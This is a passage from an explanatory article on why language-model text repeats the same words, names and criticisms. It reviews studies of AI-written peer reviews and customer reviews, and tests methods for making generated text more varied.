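This is stronger evidence of a cause than the comparison of Llama models, because OpenAI could see the reward itself. But the account is OpenAI's own, and it doesn't include the underlying counts, how much higher the answers mentioning goblins scored, or what happens when the same model trains without that reward.

### The lighthouse keeper

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) searched training data for the source of an overused story. They collected 20,000 stories from four models using simple requests such as "Write a story". Just over half mentioned a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "keeper", "clockmaker" and the names Elias, Mara and Elara. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured Elias, GPT-5.4 Mini favoured Mara and OLMo favoured Elara. Of Claude Haiku's stories, 56%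 were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Only OLMo's training data is public. Hamilton and Mimno looked at 78,958 stories from its training after the base stage and found at least one of the 11 words in 3,053 of them, or about 4%. The list includes ordinary words such as "baker" and "mayor", so not all of these are lighthouse stories. "Lighthouse" itself occurred about 10 times per million words in these training stories and 1,959 times per million in the stories OLMo wrote.

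The share of stories containing one of the words rose from 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the preferred answers for preference learning and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This would fit later training favouring this kind of story. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that such stories might be a safe choice, because many other training stories contain adult content or copyrighted characters. They leave this question for future work.

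The evidence is a correlation, because the study did not include a version of OLMo retrained without the 3,053 stories. The training and test prompts also differed. Much of the training fiction was fan fiction about existing characters, where a lighthouse keeper called Elias would not fit, while the test prompts were open-ended. To judge how much training increased the habit, we would need to know how often lighthouses appeared in training stories written for equally open-ended prompts.

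### From goblins to praise

The goblin and lighthouse investigations establish that a model's favourite wording need not be common in its training data, and the goblin case suggests that a reward for one purpose can promote a word in many other conversations. But both investigations concerned words for particular things rather than words of praise, so they don't establish that "gripping" became a favourite in the same way. It could just as well have been the most likely adjective from the start, which typicality bias or fine-tuning then made more dominant.

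A developer could check this with the method OpenAI used for goblins, by comparing the rewards for reviews of the same film with and without "gripping". If the word raised the reward, preference learning would be the likely cause. If it made no difference, the developer could next check the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning.

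## Peer reviews and customer reviews in real use

In most of the comparisons so far, researchers generated the model text themselves, often with a single prompt. People who use a model for a real review choose their own prompts, add their own notes and edit the result, so their reviews could be more varied. These reviews are harder to study because the conferences and websites that receive them rarely know which ones a model wrote.

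Scientific peer review offers some of the best data. Before a machine-learning conference accepts a paper, several researchers each write a review listing its strengths and weaknesses. Some conferences, including the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), publish every review. Reviewers finish months before the conference, so the reviews for ICLR 2027 date from autumn 2026.

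### Similar reviews of different papers

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. Pangram, which makes AI-text detectors, had classified 21% as fully AI-generated. The researchers computed an embedding for each review and averaged the cosine similarity between reviews of different papers. The average was 0.486 for the fully generated reviews and 0.467 for all the others, some of which people had written with a model's help.

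The gap is small. If the similarities follow bell curves, a random pair of generated reviews is more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The reported p-value is tiny mainly because the generated reviews alone form 126 million pairs, which the test appears to treat as independent.

The generated reviews were also longer, averaging 507 words compared with 424. When Baumann and colleagues kept only reviews of 261 to 672 words, the gap halved, with averages of 0.480 and 0.471. In a separate check, they left out the summaries and strengths, where reviewers might use the most boilerplate, and the original gap widened slightly, to 0.495 against 0.471.

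They also ran a simulation in which GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 of the papers, always with the same prompt. The table compares the share of simulated and real reviews that contain the most common phrase.

| Reviews | Similarity across papers | Most common phrase | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one prompt | 0.553 | "how does the method handle" | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.1, one prompt | 0.646 | "if not, can you comment on" | 13.3% |
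| Real, classed as fully generated | 0.486 | "this paper addresses the problem of" | 0.8% |
| Real, all others | 0.467 | "this paper addresses the problem of" | 0.5% |

Human reviews of the same 60 papers had a similarity of 0.470, so the simulated gap is many times larger than the real one. Baumann and colleagues contrast the models' repeated phrases with human phrases, none of which appeared in even 1% of reviews. No phrase reached 1% in the real reviews that Pangram classed as generated, either. So the heavy repetition in the simulation probably comes from using one model with one fixed prompt, which is like asking a single writer for every review.

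The simulated reviews were also long, averaging 1,341 words, which gives any phrase more chances to appear. "How does the method handle" is only the start of a question, and the ending, such as "missing data" or "photographs taken at night", may be specific to the paper. A better example of a stock phrase is "honest discussion of limitations and". GPT-5.1 used it in 11.7% of its reviews, and this praise could apply to almost any paper that admits its faults.

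### Longer reviews and smaller ratios

In a May 2026 benchmark, models seemed to use a less varied vocabulary than human reviewers. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. They calculated the type-token ratio of the strengths and weaknesses in each review. Human reviewers averaged 0.73, while the models ranged from 0.57 for Llama 3.3 to 0.70 for GPT-5 mini. The researchers consider this consistent with the models using more repetitive or formulaic language.

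However, the ratio falls as a text gets longer, and the human reviews averaged 155 words while the models' averaged between 194 and 516. The table estimates the human ratio if the same people had written longer reviews, using Heaps' law with the usual exponent of 0.5 and with 0.7, which may be more realistic for texts this short.

| Length in words | Expected ratio, exponent 0.5 | Expected ratio, exponent 0.7 |
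|---|---|---|
| 155 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 194 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 310 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 516 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Since even the shortest set of model reviews averaged 194 words, GPT-5 mini's ratio of 0.70 is higher than we would expect from people writing at that length. Most models wrote two to three times as much as people did. At twice the human length, the expected ratio is 0.52 to 0.59, close to the bottom of the models' range, so length could explain the lower ratios of most models.

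Llama 3.3 wrote the shortest reviews of any model, yet its ratio of 0.57 is well below the 0.65 to 0.68 expected for reviews of that length. It also wrote unusually long sentences. But even a properly corrected ratio wouldn't show whether Llama asked the same question in hundreds of reviews.

### Whether the criticisms repeat

Two reviewers can use similar wording and still find different faults in a paper. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (November 2026) therefore counted shared criticisms instead of comparing wording. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, listed the problems each review raised, then grouped problems from different reviews of the same paper if a single fix would solve them. For example, if two reviewers each ask for a comparison with a rival method, their requests count as one shared problem only if they name the same method.

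overlap = number of shared problems / number of problems in the shorter list

If one review raises six problems, another raises eight, and they share one, the overlap is 1/6, or 17%. The table shows the averages for ICLR. MELD detects text that a model wrote or edited, and a "flagged" review is one that scored above MELD's threshold.

| | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 19,461 | 40,559 |
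| Flagged reviews | 44.6% | 62.7% |
| Overlap, all pairs | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Overlap, neither review flagged | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| Overlap, both reviews flagged | 14.1% | 27.5% |
| Problems per review | 7.20 | 7.31 |
| New problems in a third review | 6.12 | 5.46 |

The overlap nearly doubled in a year, after staying between 8.9% and 10.8% from 2020 to 2025. The earlier figures are not strictly comparable with the last two, because they come from final reviews and the last two come from reviews still under discussion. The change was smaller for authors. Two reviews of a paper shared 0.61 problems on average for ICLR 2026 and 1.10 for ICLR 2027, but a third review contained only 11% fewer new problems.

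The measurement depends on a language model's judgement of which criticisms match. Gusev repeated it on a smaller sample with three other models. Overlap rose with all four models, by 7.0 to 9.6 points. But no people checked the grouping, so the models could share an error.

A change to the review form may also have contributed. ICLR asked reviewers to list "weaknesses" for the 2026 conference and "critical weaknesses" for the 2027 conference. Reviewers who focus on a paper's most serious problems might agree more often even without using a model. But reviewers did not list fewer problems under the new form, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

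Comparing reviews of the same paper avoids this difficulty, because all its reviewers fill in the same form. Gusev looked at papers with at least two flagged and two unflagged reviews. Pairs of flagged reviews overlapped 3.0 points more than pairs of unflagged reviews at ICLR 2024 and 2025, and 4.5 points more at ICLR 2026 and 2027. A different estimate, which also uses papers with three reviews, gives a gap of 7.7 points for 2026 and 2027. A similar estimate across five journal sources gives 5.4 points.

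All these gaps are smaller than the 13-point gap between flagged and unflagged pairs in the table's last column. Some of that gap probably comes from differences between papers, such as an obvious flaw that every reviewer would mention. GPT-6 Luna also missed more matching criticisms in papers with no flagged reviews, which exaggerates the differences in comparisons between papers.

Two reviews in the same polished style might be easier to match even if their content is no more alike. To test this, Gusev had GPT-6 Luna rewrite pairs of older human reviews for 600 ICLR papers while keeping their content. Polishing the language raised overlap by 0.5 points. Rewriting each review from an outline raised it by 0.9 points with Luna and 1.2 with another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. These estimates have wide margins of error, and the true effect behind the 0.9 estimate could plausibly be as large as about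 2.5 points. Style alone is unlikely to explain the 4.5-point gap, but it could explain much of the earlier 3.0-point gap.

Overlap also rose among unflagged pairs, and Gusev attributes 3.7 points of the 9.3-point total increase to this. Reviewers may be asking a model for criticisms and writing them up in their own words, which no text detector can identify. Another possibility is that the number of papers doubled and many new reviewers noticed only the obvious problems. Gusev offers the first explanation as speculation, and neither has been tested.

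### One generated review or several

A single generated review among human ones may reduce variety only slightly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, with the help of 45 scientists. It found that two AI reviewers raised the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI reviewer barely reduced the variety of criticisms, because AI and human reviewers seldom made the same ones. Gusev also cites *Do AI reviewers converge?* by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), which found that generated reviews are more alike than human ones.

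Stock phrases become a problem when several reviewers of the same paper use models. If a share s of reviewers use models independently, both reviewers will have used one in s² of pairs. This is 4% of pairs when 20% of reviewers use a model and 36% when 60% do. At ICLR, where 62.7% of reviews were flagged, we would expect both reviews to be flagged in 39% of pairs, close to the actual figure of 40.4%.

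Suppose the journal figures applied to a whole conference, and a generated review overlapped with a human one as little as two human reviews overlap with each other. The average overlap would rise from 3.4% with no generated reviews to 4.1% if a fifth were generated, and to 9.7% if three fifths were. Overlap at a conference could therefore barely change in the first years of model use and rise sharply soon afterwards.

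The kinds of criticism have changed as well. Complaints about clarity fell from 24% of all criticisms at ICLR in 2020–2022 to 10% at ICLR 2027, while requests for a wider range of experiments rose from 13% to 18%. Li and colleagues found that nearly all of the 12 models in the benchmark devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than people did, in one case by 20 percentage points. Reviewers' use of models could explain part of the change at ICLR, but many authors also now use models to tidy up their papers, which may leave less unclear writing to criticize.

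Comparing embeddings of whole reviews would not have revealed the jump in shared criticisms. Gusev rescaled embedding similarity so that 0 is the usual similarity between reviews of different papers in the same field and 1 means identical. Reviews of the same paper scored 0.65 for ICLR 2026 and 0.66 for ICLR 2027, while the overlap in criticisms nearly doubled. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their embedding scores, which cannot show whether generated reviews raise the same objections.

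### Errors in detecting generated reviews

Of the ICLR 2026 reviews, the detector Pangram classed 21% as fully generated, while two other detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, flagged 44.6% and 16.5%. The figures differ partly because the detectors use different definitions, and MELD's also covers editing. Gusev tested MELD and GigaCheck on texts of known origin.

| Text | Flagged by MELD | Flagged by GigaCheck |
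|---|---|---|
| Human reviews from before 2023 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Human reviews that a model polished | 39.5% | 7.7% |
| Reviews that a model rewrote from an outline of a person's points | 99.2% | 92.1% |
| Reviews that five models wrote from the paper alone | 100% | 65.6% |

The figures in the first row are low because Gusev set each detector's threshold to flag one in a thousand old reviews. The error rate could be higher for people writing in 2026, who may have picked up phrases from the models they use.

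The third row matters most for studies of variety. Both detectors flag almost all of these reviews, even though the criticisms are a person's own. A reviewer who rewords a model's criticisms in plain, clumsy English will probably not be flagged. The detectors test only who produced the wording, so they can't establish who thought of the criticisms, which is what matters for peer review.

If a detector makes random mistakes, it puts some generated reviews in the human group and some human reviews in the generated group, so the measured gap is smaller than the real one. Systematic mistakes can make the measured gap larger. A detector that mistakes formulaic human writing for a model's would flag formulaic reviews, which would look alike because of how they were selected. Gusev checked for this by treating the 45% of reviews from 2020 to 2023 with the highest MELD scores as if they were flagged.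 These reviews overlapped no more than the rest in 2020 to 2022, and only 0.2 points more in 2023. The same kind of check with Pangram's detector would help interpret the small gap that Baumann and colleagues found.

Baumann and colleagues tested Pangram's labels differently, using 58 cases in which a paper's authors had publicly accused a reviewer of using AI. Pangram had classed 50 of those reviews as fully generated. This suggests that the detector catches blatant cases, such as reviews that cite nonexistent papers, but it is weaker evidence that the detector would catch a careful reviewer who edits a model's draft.

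Even a perfect detector wouldn't establish that models cause the overlap. Reviewers choose whether to use a model, and those who do may be busier or know less about the topic. They might have raised only the most obvious problems without one too. Comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers but not between reviewers.

An experiment could settle this. ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, randomly assigned papers and reviewers to a policy that banned language models or one that allowed limited use. According to Gusev, reviews under the limited-use policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, while scores and decisions hardly changed. Outside researchers can't calculate the overlap under each policy because the public records don't show which one applied to each review. Of the surveyed reviewers under the ban, 22.5% said they had used a model anyway.

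### Customer reviews before and after new models

Customer reviews are shorter than peer reviews, and people have more reason to fake them. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) studied 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews of businesses from 2023 and 2024 without using detectors. They compared the seven days before and after each of ten dates on which OpenAI cut prices or released a model. If cheaper or better models lead to more generated reviews, the reviews should change after these dates.

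Reviews also change for other reasons, such as holidays, so the study needed a comparison group. Trustpilot marks a review as verified if it has confirmed that the customer dealt with the business. Lerman and colleagues assume that verified reviews are much less likely to be generated, and calculate

effect = (unverified after − unverified before) − (verified after − verified before)

To measure how similar the reviews were, the researchers grouped them by company, verification status and week, and kept groups of at least ten reviews. For each group, they calculated the reviews' average cosine similarity to the group's centre, which equals one minus the cosine diversity.

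Lerman and colleagues found no increase in sameness. The average similarity before the events was 0.604, and the estimated effect was −0.0009, with a standard error of 0.0006. Review length didn't change significantly. Ratings shifted slightly. Among unverified reviews, relative to verified ones, the share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46. The researchers suggest that some businesses used the new models to attack competitors.

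The result for sameness doesn't mean that generated reviews are as varied as human ones, because the effect might be too small to detect. Suppose the share of generated reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, the same as the rise in one-star reviews, and each one was 0.1 more similar to the centre than the review it replaced. Average similarity would rise by only about 0.0003, half the standard error. A few extra complaints among mostly enthusiastic reviews would also make a group more varied, which could hide any repetition among the complaints.

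The study also can't detect repetition by businesses that were already using a model and carried on, because it measures changes around particular dates. Trustpilot removes about 6% of submitted reviews as fake. If its software looks for repeated wording, the most repetitive generated reviews would be missing from the data.

Even before the events, unverified reviews were more alike than verified ones by 0.036, forty times the estimated change. This gap is poor evidence of AI use because unverified reviews were also about 35 words longer and much more negative than verified reviews of the same company, and either difference could affect the embeddings.

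### Hotel reviews with and without a person's draft

The last study, *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (Ziv, Unger and Geva, 2026), returns to text that researchers generated, but also measures what happens when a recommender system uses that text. The researchers started with 56,593 hotel reviews that people posted on TripAdvisor between 2002 and 2012. GPT-4o mini wrote two new versions of each. For the refined version, it received the person's review and ratings and was told to improve the text. For the other, it received only ratings and facts about the hotel and the stay, such as a cleanliness score, the hotel's location and the month of the visit.

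| | Human | Refined from a draft | Generated from ratings and facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between reviews | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.842 |
| Average length in words | 188 | 265 | 201 |
| Different words in the whole set | 193,493 | 103,269 | 18,299 |

The similarity scores come from embeddings of 1,000 reviews, and larger samples gave consistent results. They help show whether generated text is uniform because the model lacks context or because training has narrowed its output. Without a draft, the model had the five-star rating for service but not details such as a porter finding someone's lost passport. Giving it the person's draft reduced similarity from 0.57 to 0.51, closing more than half of the gap to the human figure of 0.47. This suggests that missing context explains much of the uniformity.

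The refined reviews were still more alike than the originals, even though people had supplied the content. The model may have added stock phrases around the details or left some details out. The prompt somewhat encouraged this, since it included instructions to write a coherent review that was suitable for posting and matched the star rating.

The small difference in type-token ratio between the human and refined reviews means little, because the refined ones were 41% longer. The reviews generated without a draft were only 7% longer than the human ones, so their lower ratio is more convincing.

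The human reviews contained over ten times as many different words as those generated without a draft, and length cannot explain the difference. As with the Goodreads reviews, though, misspellings and names probably make up much of it. The refined reviews support this suspicion, because they kept much of the human content but contained about 90,000 fewer different words, a drop that correcting spelling could easily cause.

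Ziv and colleagues also generated versions in different tones. The critical and constructive versions were about equally long, averaging 265 and 259 words, but the critical ones used 28,741 different words and the constructive ones 20,909. This fits the idea that criticism uses a wider vocabulary than praise, and that models lose variety by praising nearly everything.

The researchers then trained a recommender system to predict how many stars a user would give a hotel, using past ratings, the user's recent reviews and recent reviews of the hotel. Without reviews, its typical error (root mean square) was 1.154 stars. Human reviews reduced this to 1.014 and refined reviews to 1.029, so refined reviews gave about nine tenths of the benefit of human ones. Reviews generated without a draft also helped, though less than human ones.

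Refining the reviews hurt performance more when the system had to choose hotels for a particular user. The researchers gave the system 100 hotels, one of which the user had visited and rated five stars, and gave it a higher score the nearer it ranked that hotel to the top. It scored 0.061 without reviews, 0.078 with human reviews and 0.067 with refined reviews. The improvement from refined reviews over no reviews was not statistically significant.

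One explanation is that predicting a rating mostly requires knowing how satisfied people were, which a general phrase such as "a wonderful stay" can convey. Choosing the right hotel depends more on a guest's particular tastes, such as wanting a quiet room or a short walk to the beach. But refining changed the length and tone of the reviews as well as their variety, and the study did not test these changes separately.

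## Tests of ways to make generated text more varied

Starting from a person's draft made GPT-4o mini's hotel reviews more varied, but researchers have also tried remedies that need less human work. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) groups these remedies by whether they change the prompt, the way software picks tokens, or the model's training, and proposes one of its own.

Few methods for making generated text more varied have been tested on evaluative text. Wu and colleagues tested temperature and personas on book reviews, and Yoon and colleagues tested pickiness on opinions about films. Atwal, Tieu and colleagues tested increasingly detailed prompts on product reviews in *Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Review Generation with Diverse Writing Styles Using LLMs* (2025). Most other tests use stories, names, short lists or survey answers.

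### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling needs only a prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and a probability for each, instead of a single joke. The user can also ask only for unusual answers, such as those with a probability below 10%.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the method along with their account of typicality bias, reason that each kind of request has its own most likely response. A request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while a request for several jokes with probabilities gets a spread of jokes, which should be closer to what the base model learnt. Models asked to name a US state kept answering California or Texas. When asked for states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities that were, on average, close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

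On poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of ordinary prompts and raised human evaluators' scores by 25.7%. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. Quality fell when the researchers asked for too many answers in one reply, so they usually asked for about five. They did not test the method on reviews.

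A list limits repetition even if the probabilities are meaningless. Suppose a model writes five film reviews in each reply and never repeats an adjective within a reply. "Gripping" can appear in at most 200 of 1,000 reviews, compared with 637 in the earlier example. But all 200 replies could contain the same five adjectives, because the model writes each reply without access to the others. The gain also disappears if users always keep the answer with the highest probability.

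*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request to list every answer, using questions with many correct answers. The table shows the share of possible answers that two models covered in their first 50 answers.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a list | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| The same request, with probabilities | 84.3% | 89.8% |
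| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 68.6% | 79.2% |

Asking for probabilities helped Llama slightly and hurt GPT-4o, so much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list. However, Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling had an advantage over lists in creative writing, which has no fixed set of answers. Reviews are more like creative writing in this respect, but neither result shows which prompt would work better for them.

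### More detailed prompts for product reviews

Atwal and colleagues wrote three levels of prompt. In the first, they gave the model some example reviews and asked for new ones with a similar style and spread of ratings. In the second, they limited the products to clothing and asked for varied vocabulary, a different experience in each review and nothing "generic". For the third, software scored each batch of reviews on six criteria, including vocabulary, sentiment and length, and added an instruction to the next prompt for each criterion that the batch failed.

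GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the first two prompts, but only ChatGPT received the third. The table shows ChatGPT's results. The "average link" is the average length of the links in a minimum spanning tree, the network that connects all the reviews with the smallest total embedding distance. Longer links mean that neighbouring reviews are less alike.

| Measure | First prompt | Second prompt | Third prompt | Real Amazon reviews |
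|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.239 | 0.004 |
| Share of three-word sequences that are distinct | 0.934 | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.659 |
| Average link | 0.000078 | 0.000026 | 0.000914 | 0.0642 |
| Names, places, dates and similar items per review | 0.164 | 0.265 | 0.262 | 0.711 |

The real reviews seem the least varied in the first two rows only because there are 2.5 million of them. The third row is more encouraging, since the average link was about 12 times as long with the third prompt as with the first. Some of this increase may come from shorter reviews, because the third prompt required a quarter of them to have ten words or fewer. Atwal and colleagues represented each review by the average of its words' embeddings, which varies more when there are fewer words. The gap between the third prompt and the real reviews is also hard to interpret, because the researchers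 trained a separate embedding model on each dataset.

The second prompt made neighbouring reviews more alike, even though it asked for distinct ones. It also confined the reviews to clothing and made them longer, and either change could have made them more alike.

It is unclear whether the added instructions produced specific wording or just different stock phrases. One of Claude's reviews from the first prompt calls a product "complete garbage" that broke within a day. One from the second prompt begins "These jeans exceeded my expectations" and praises the waist, the length and the material. This second review is longer and mentions more aspects of the product, but "exceeded my expectations" fits almost any purchase, and the rest fits most jeans that someone likes. Another review from the second prompt, about a beanie that the buyer's daughter refuses to take off, is much more specific.

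Counts of names, places and dates are also inconclusive. They rose from the first prompt to the second but not from the second to the third. As a share of all words, they reached the level of real reviews with the third prompt. But the software that finds them makes many errors in short texts and once labelled "Cheaply", in "Cheaply made", as an organisation. When the researchers inspected 1,000 real reviews with a high share of such items, only 10% to 20% contained sensitive details. In most of the rest, capital letters had caused labelling errors.

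The more detailed prompts also led to more mentions of relatives, height, weight and clothing sizes. Atwal and colleagues treat this as a privacy risk because a model might reproduce details about real customers from its training data.

### Banning words and names

OpenAI's sample instruction for GPT-6, with its list of words to avoid, assumes that a model will replace a banned word with something better. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested this assumption on the names of fictional characters, which are easier to count than phrases. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages and measured the probability that two characters chosen at random share a name:

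S = Σᵢ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here cᵢ is the number of characters with name i, and N is the number of named characters. The researchers split S into the part from names that a model already used often, meaning for at least 2% of its characters in ordinary stories, and the part from all other names.

One strategy was to give each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and tell it not to use them. The part of S from these favoured names fell from 0.0703 to 0.0021, but the part from other names rose from about 0.003 to 0.0142. Gemma, a Google model, began to use "Hemlock", and Llama 3.3, which rarely names characters unless asked, named 78 characters "Zorvath". In English stories, the share of names that appear in official US records fell from 52% to 20%.

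Banning a list of names cut total repetition from about 0.073 to 0.016, a drop of more than three quarters, though the names became odder. Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that such lists merely move the repetition to new names, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did worse, making repetition slightly more common in 13 of the 20 models, though the average change was not statistically significant.

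A better strategy was to have the model write the story with placeholders for names, then list five sets of names with probabilities. Software drew one set at random according to these probabilities and inserted it, which reduced S by 89%. The placeholders alone can't explain the improvement, because "Elara" was still the most common name for 8 of 19 models when they filled in the placeholders without offering alternatives.

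The last improvement was to keep a record of how often the model had used each name, both in its ordinary stories and in the current run. Where possible, software rejected any set of candidate names that included one with a share of 2% or more, then chose the most probable of the remaining sets. This brought the total reduction to 95%. Without the record, one Qwen model named 9% to 12% of its characters "Elara" throughout a run of 209 stories.

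The method used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. Three readers, one of them an author of the study, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced each story. They slightly preferred the new names for naturalness and the ordinary stories for creativity, but neither preference was statistically significant.

A name can easily be replaced without changing the rest of the story, but replacing a phrase such as "keeps me on the edge of my seat" may require a new sentence. Mozo Quesada and colleagues suggest that banning "shimmer" could make "glimmer" more common, but they have not tested this. They counted the four-word openings of sentences and found that instructions to avoid clichés mostly left these openings as repetitive as before. In one case, the most common opening's share rose from 32.5% to 53.8%.

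A ban also does nothing about generality, since "riveting" fits about as many films as "gripping".

### Asking for a different story

Telling a model what to avoid also does little to vary whole stories. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) collected stories by people and by ten models for each of 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where people write stories on request. In each comparison, a person or a program decided which of two stories was closer in plot and theme to a third.

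When the third story was by a model, another story by the same model was usually closer to it, in 80% to 90% of comparisons for most models. When the third story was by a person, another human story was closer to it than a model's story only 30.8% of the time. Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret the models' stories as a generic average of what people write.

They then had models take turns writing stories. Each model received all of its group's earlier stories and an instruction to make the next one as different as possible. The story chosen as closest to a given story was less often by the same model, but generated stories still resembled each other much more than they resembled human ones.

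Temperature had little effect on models trained with preference learning. The researchers tried values from 0.2 to 1 on three versions of OLMo 3 from different stages of training. Only the version trained with supervised fine-tuning alone changed much. Its own stories won 99.2% of comparisons at a temperature of 0.2 and 76.9% at 1. Top-p had no consistent effect.

These tests may understate the benefit, because they record which story is closer but not how close it is. If the instruction doubled the distance from each generated story to every other story, the comparisons between those stories would come out the same. Also, the program that judged these tests agreed with human judges only 77% of the time. The results still show that the instruction did not make generated stories as different from each other as human stories are.

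### Rewarding rare answers

Developers can change what preference learning rewards. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, start from a common method that trains a model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The usual pair consists of the best and worst answers according to a scoring model. Their version chooses the pair differently:

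1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and the scoring model rates them.
2. Answers near the top of the range of scores form a good group, and answers near the bottom form a poor group.
3. The rarest answer in the good group becomes the preferred one, and the most common answer in the poor group becomes the rejected one.

The setting ρ determines the size of the groups. If scores run from 0 to 100 and ρ is 30%, the good group contains answers that score at least 70 and the poor group those that score 30 or less. Rarity can mean a low probability under the model or the use of words that few other answers contain. A good review that calls a film "claustrophobic" could then be chosen over a poor one that calls it "gripping". Good reviews that say "gripping" would not count as rejected answers, so the method discourages the word only indirectly.

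In the first test, Lanchantin and colleagues asked a model 10,000 times for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. They divided the number of different names by the number of correctly formatted answers. For first names, the result was 11.6% with ordinary preference learning on answers that the model generated during training, and 52.0% with the new method. The average over names, cities and occupations rose from 8.5% to 54.1%. The paper reports this as a 45.6% gain, but the increase is 45.6 percentage points, and the new figure is more than six times the old one.

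The original Llama model's figure of 30.5% is not comparable, because fewer than half of its answers had the correct format. It covers only about 4,600 answers, and such ratios fall as a sample grows.

In a second test, models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. At a ρ of 30%, the new method produced 74.6% more different words than ordinary preference learning, and the quality score fell by 6.4%. For "The Eyes of the World", the ordinary model used "witness" in 11 of 16 lists. With the new method, no word appeared more than five times. The most frequent words included "omniscient", "ominous" and "enigmatic", which would suit many other mysterious titles.

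In the third test, the original Llama model wrote one-paragraph stories from these lists. The new method produced only 15% more different words than ordinary preference learning, and its quality score was 2.3% lower. Most of the variety in the lists did not appear in the stories. In both of these tests, the scoring model that measured quality had also helped choose the training pairs, so the real loss of quality could be larger.

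### Giving variety its own weight

Slocum and colleagues change the penalty instead of the pairs. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, keeps β for the pull towards the reference model and gives the reward for variety a weight of its own, α. Training then maximises

average reward + α × (entropy of the new model) − β × (cross-entropy with the reference model)

and the best probabilities are

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y) / α)

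Suppose 60% of raters prefer "gripping", 40% prefer "absorbing", and the reference model uses both equally often. If α and β are both 0.1, as in ordinary training, the model writes "gripping" 98% of the time. Raising α to 0.2 lowers this to 88%, and raising α to 1 lowers it to 60%, the same as the share of raters who prefer the word.

At an α of 1 and a β of 0.1, the formula raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 0.1. An answer that was 1,000 times less likely than another becomes only about half as likely if both receive the same reward. The drawback is that filtering out bad writing then depends almost entirely on the scoring model. Slocum and colleagues found that intermediate values worked best in practice.

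The method works like a temperature of α/β applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. Raising the ordinary temperature makes errors more likely at every token. If the chance of a nonsense token rises from 0.01% to 1%, the share of 200-token answers with no nonsense falls from 98% to 13%. Raising the temperature for whole answers doesn't change their order of probability, so a garbled answer stays less likely than a good one that ranked above it.

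Slocum and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model this way and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 chat prompts. They paired each of three measures of diversity with each of three measures of quality. The new method gave a better trade-off than ordinary training with a raised temperature in all nine pairs, and a better one than other ways of filtering tokens, including top-p, in six. Quality fell as α rose, but the answers never became mostly nonsense.

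The printed examples include no prompts for reviews. One prompt is for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative. Both stories from the ordinary model are about a Dr. Amelia and her father. At a temperature of 1.4, one of its stories breaks down into fragments of code. With an α/β of 2, the new model writes about Dr. Alanna and her mother, then about Dr. Emma Hughes and her sister. The names and relatives differ, but in both stories the doctor sits with a seriously ill relative, so the plot is much the same.

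### Matching human variety

All these methods aim for more variety, but a model can also vary more than people do. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, therefore compare models with a human target. They use the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

C = Σ p(y)²

R = C(model) / C(people)

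R is 1 when the model repeats itself as often as people do, above 1 when it repeats itself more often, and below 1 when it is too varied.

The four adjectives that could follow "The film was" show both kinds of mismatch. Suppose human reviewers use them in the proportions for a temperature of 1, which gives a collision probability of 0.47. At a temperature of 0.5, a model's R is about 1.6. At a temperature of 2, R is about 0.7, and the model produces "talky" four times as often as people do. A diversity score would rank this second model above the human reviewers, but a developer who used the model to simulate those reviewers would get too many complaints about dialogue.

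Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models on three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and gave a question with its possible answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had a typical R between 1.61 and 2.92. After supervised fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples of real people's answers, the typical R was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

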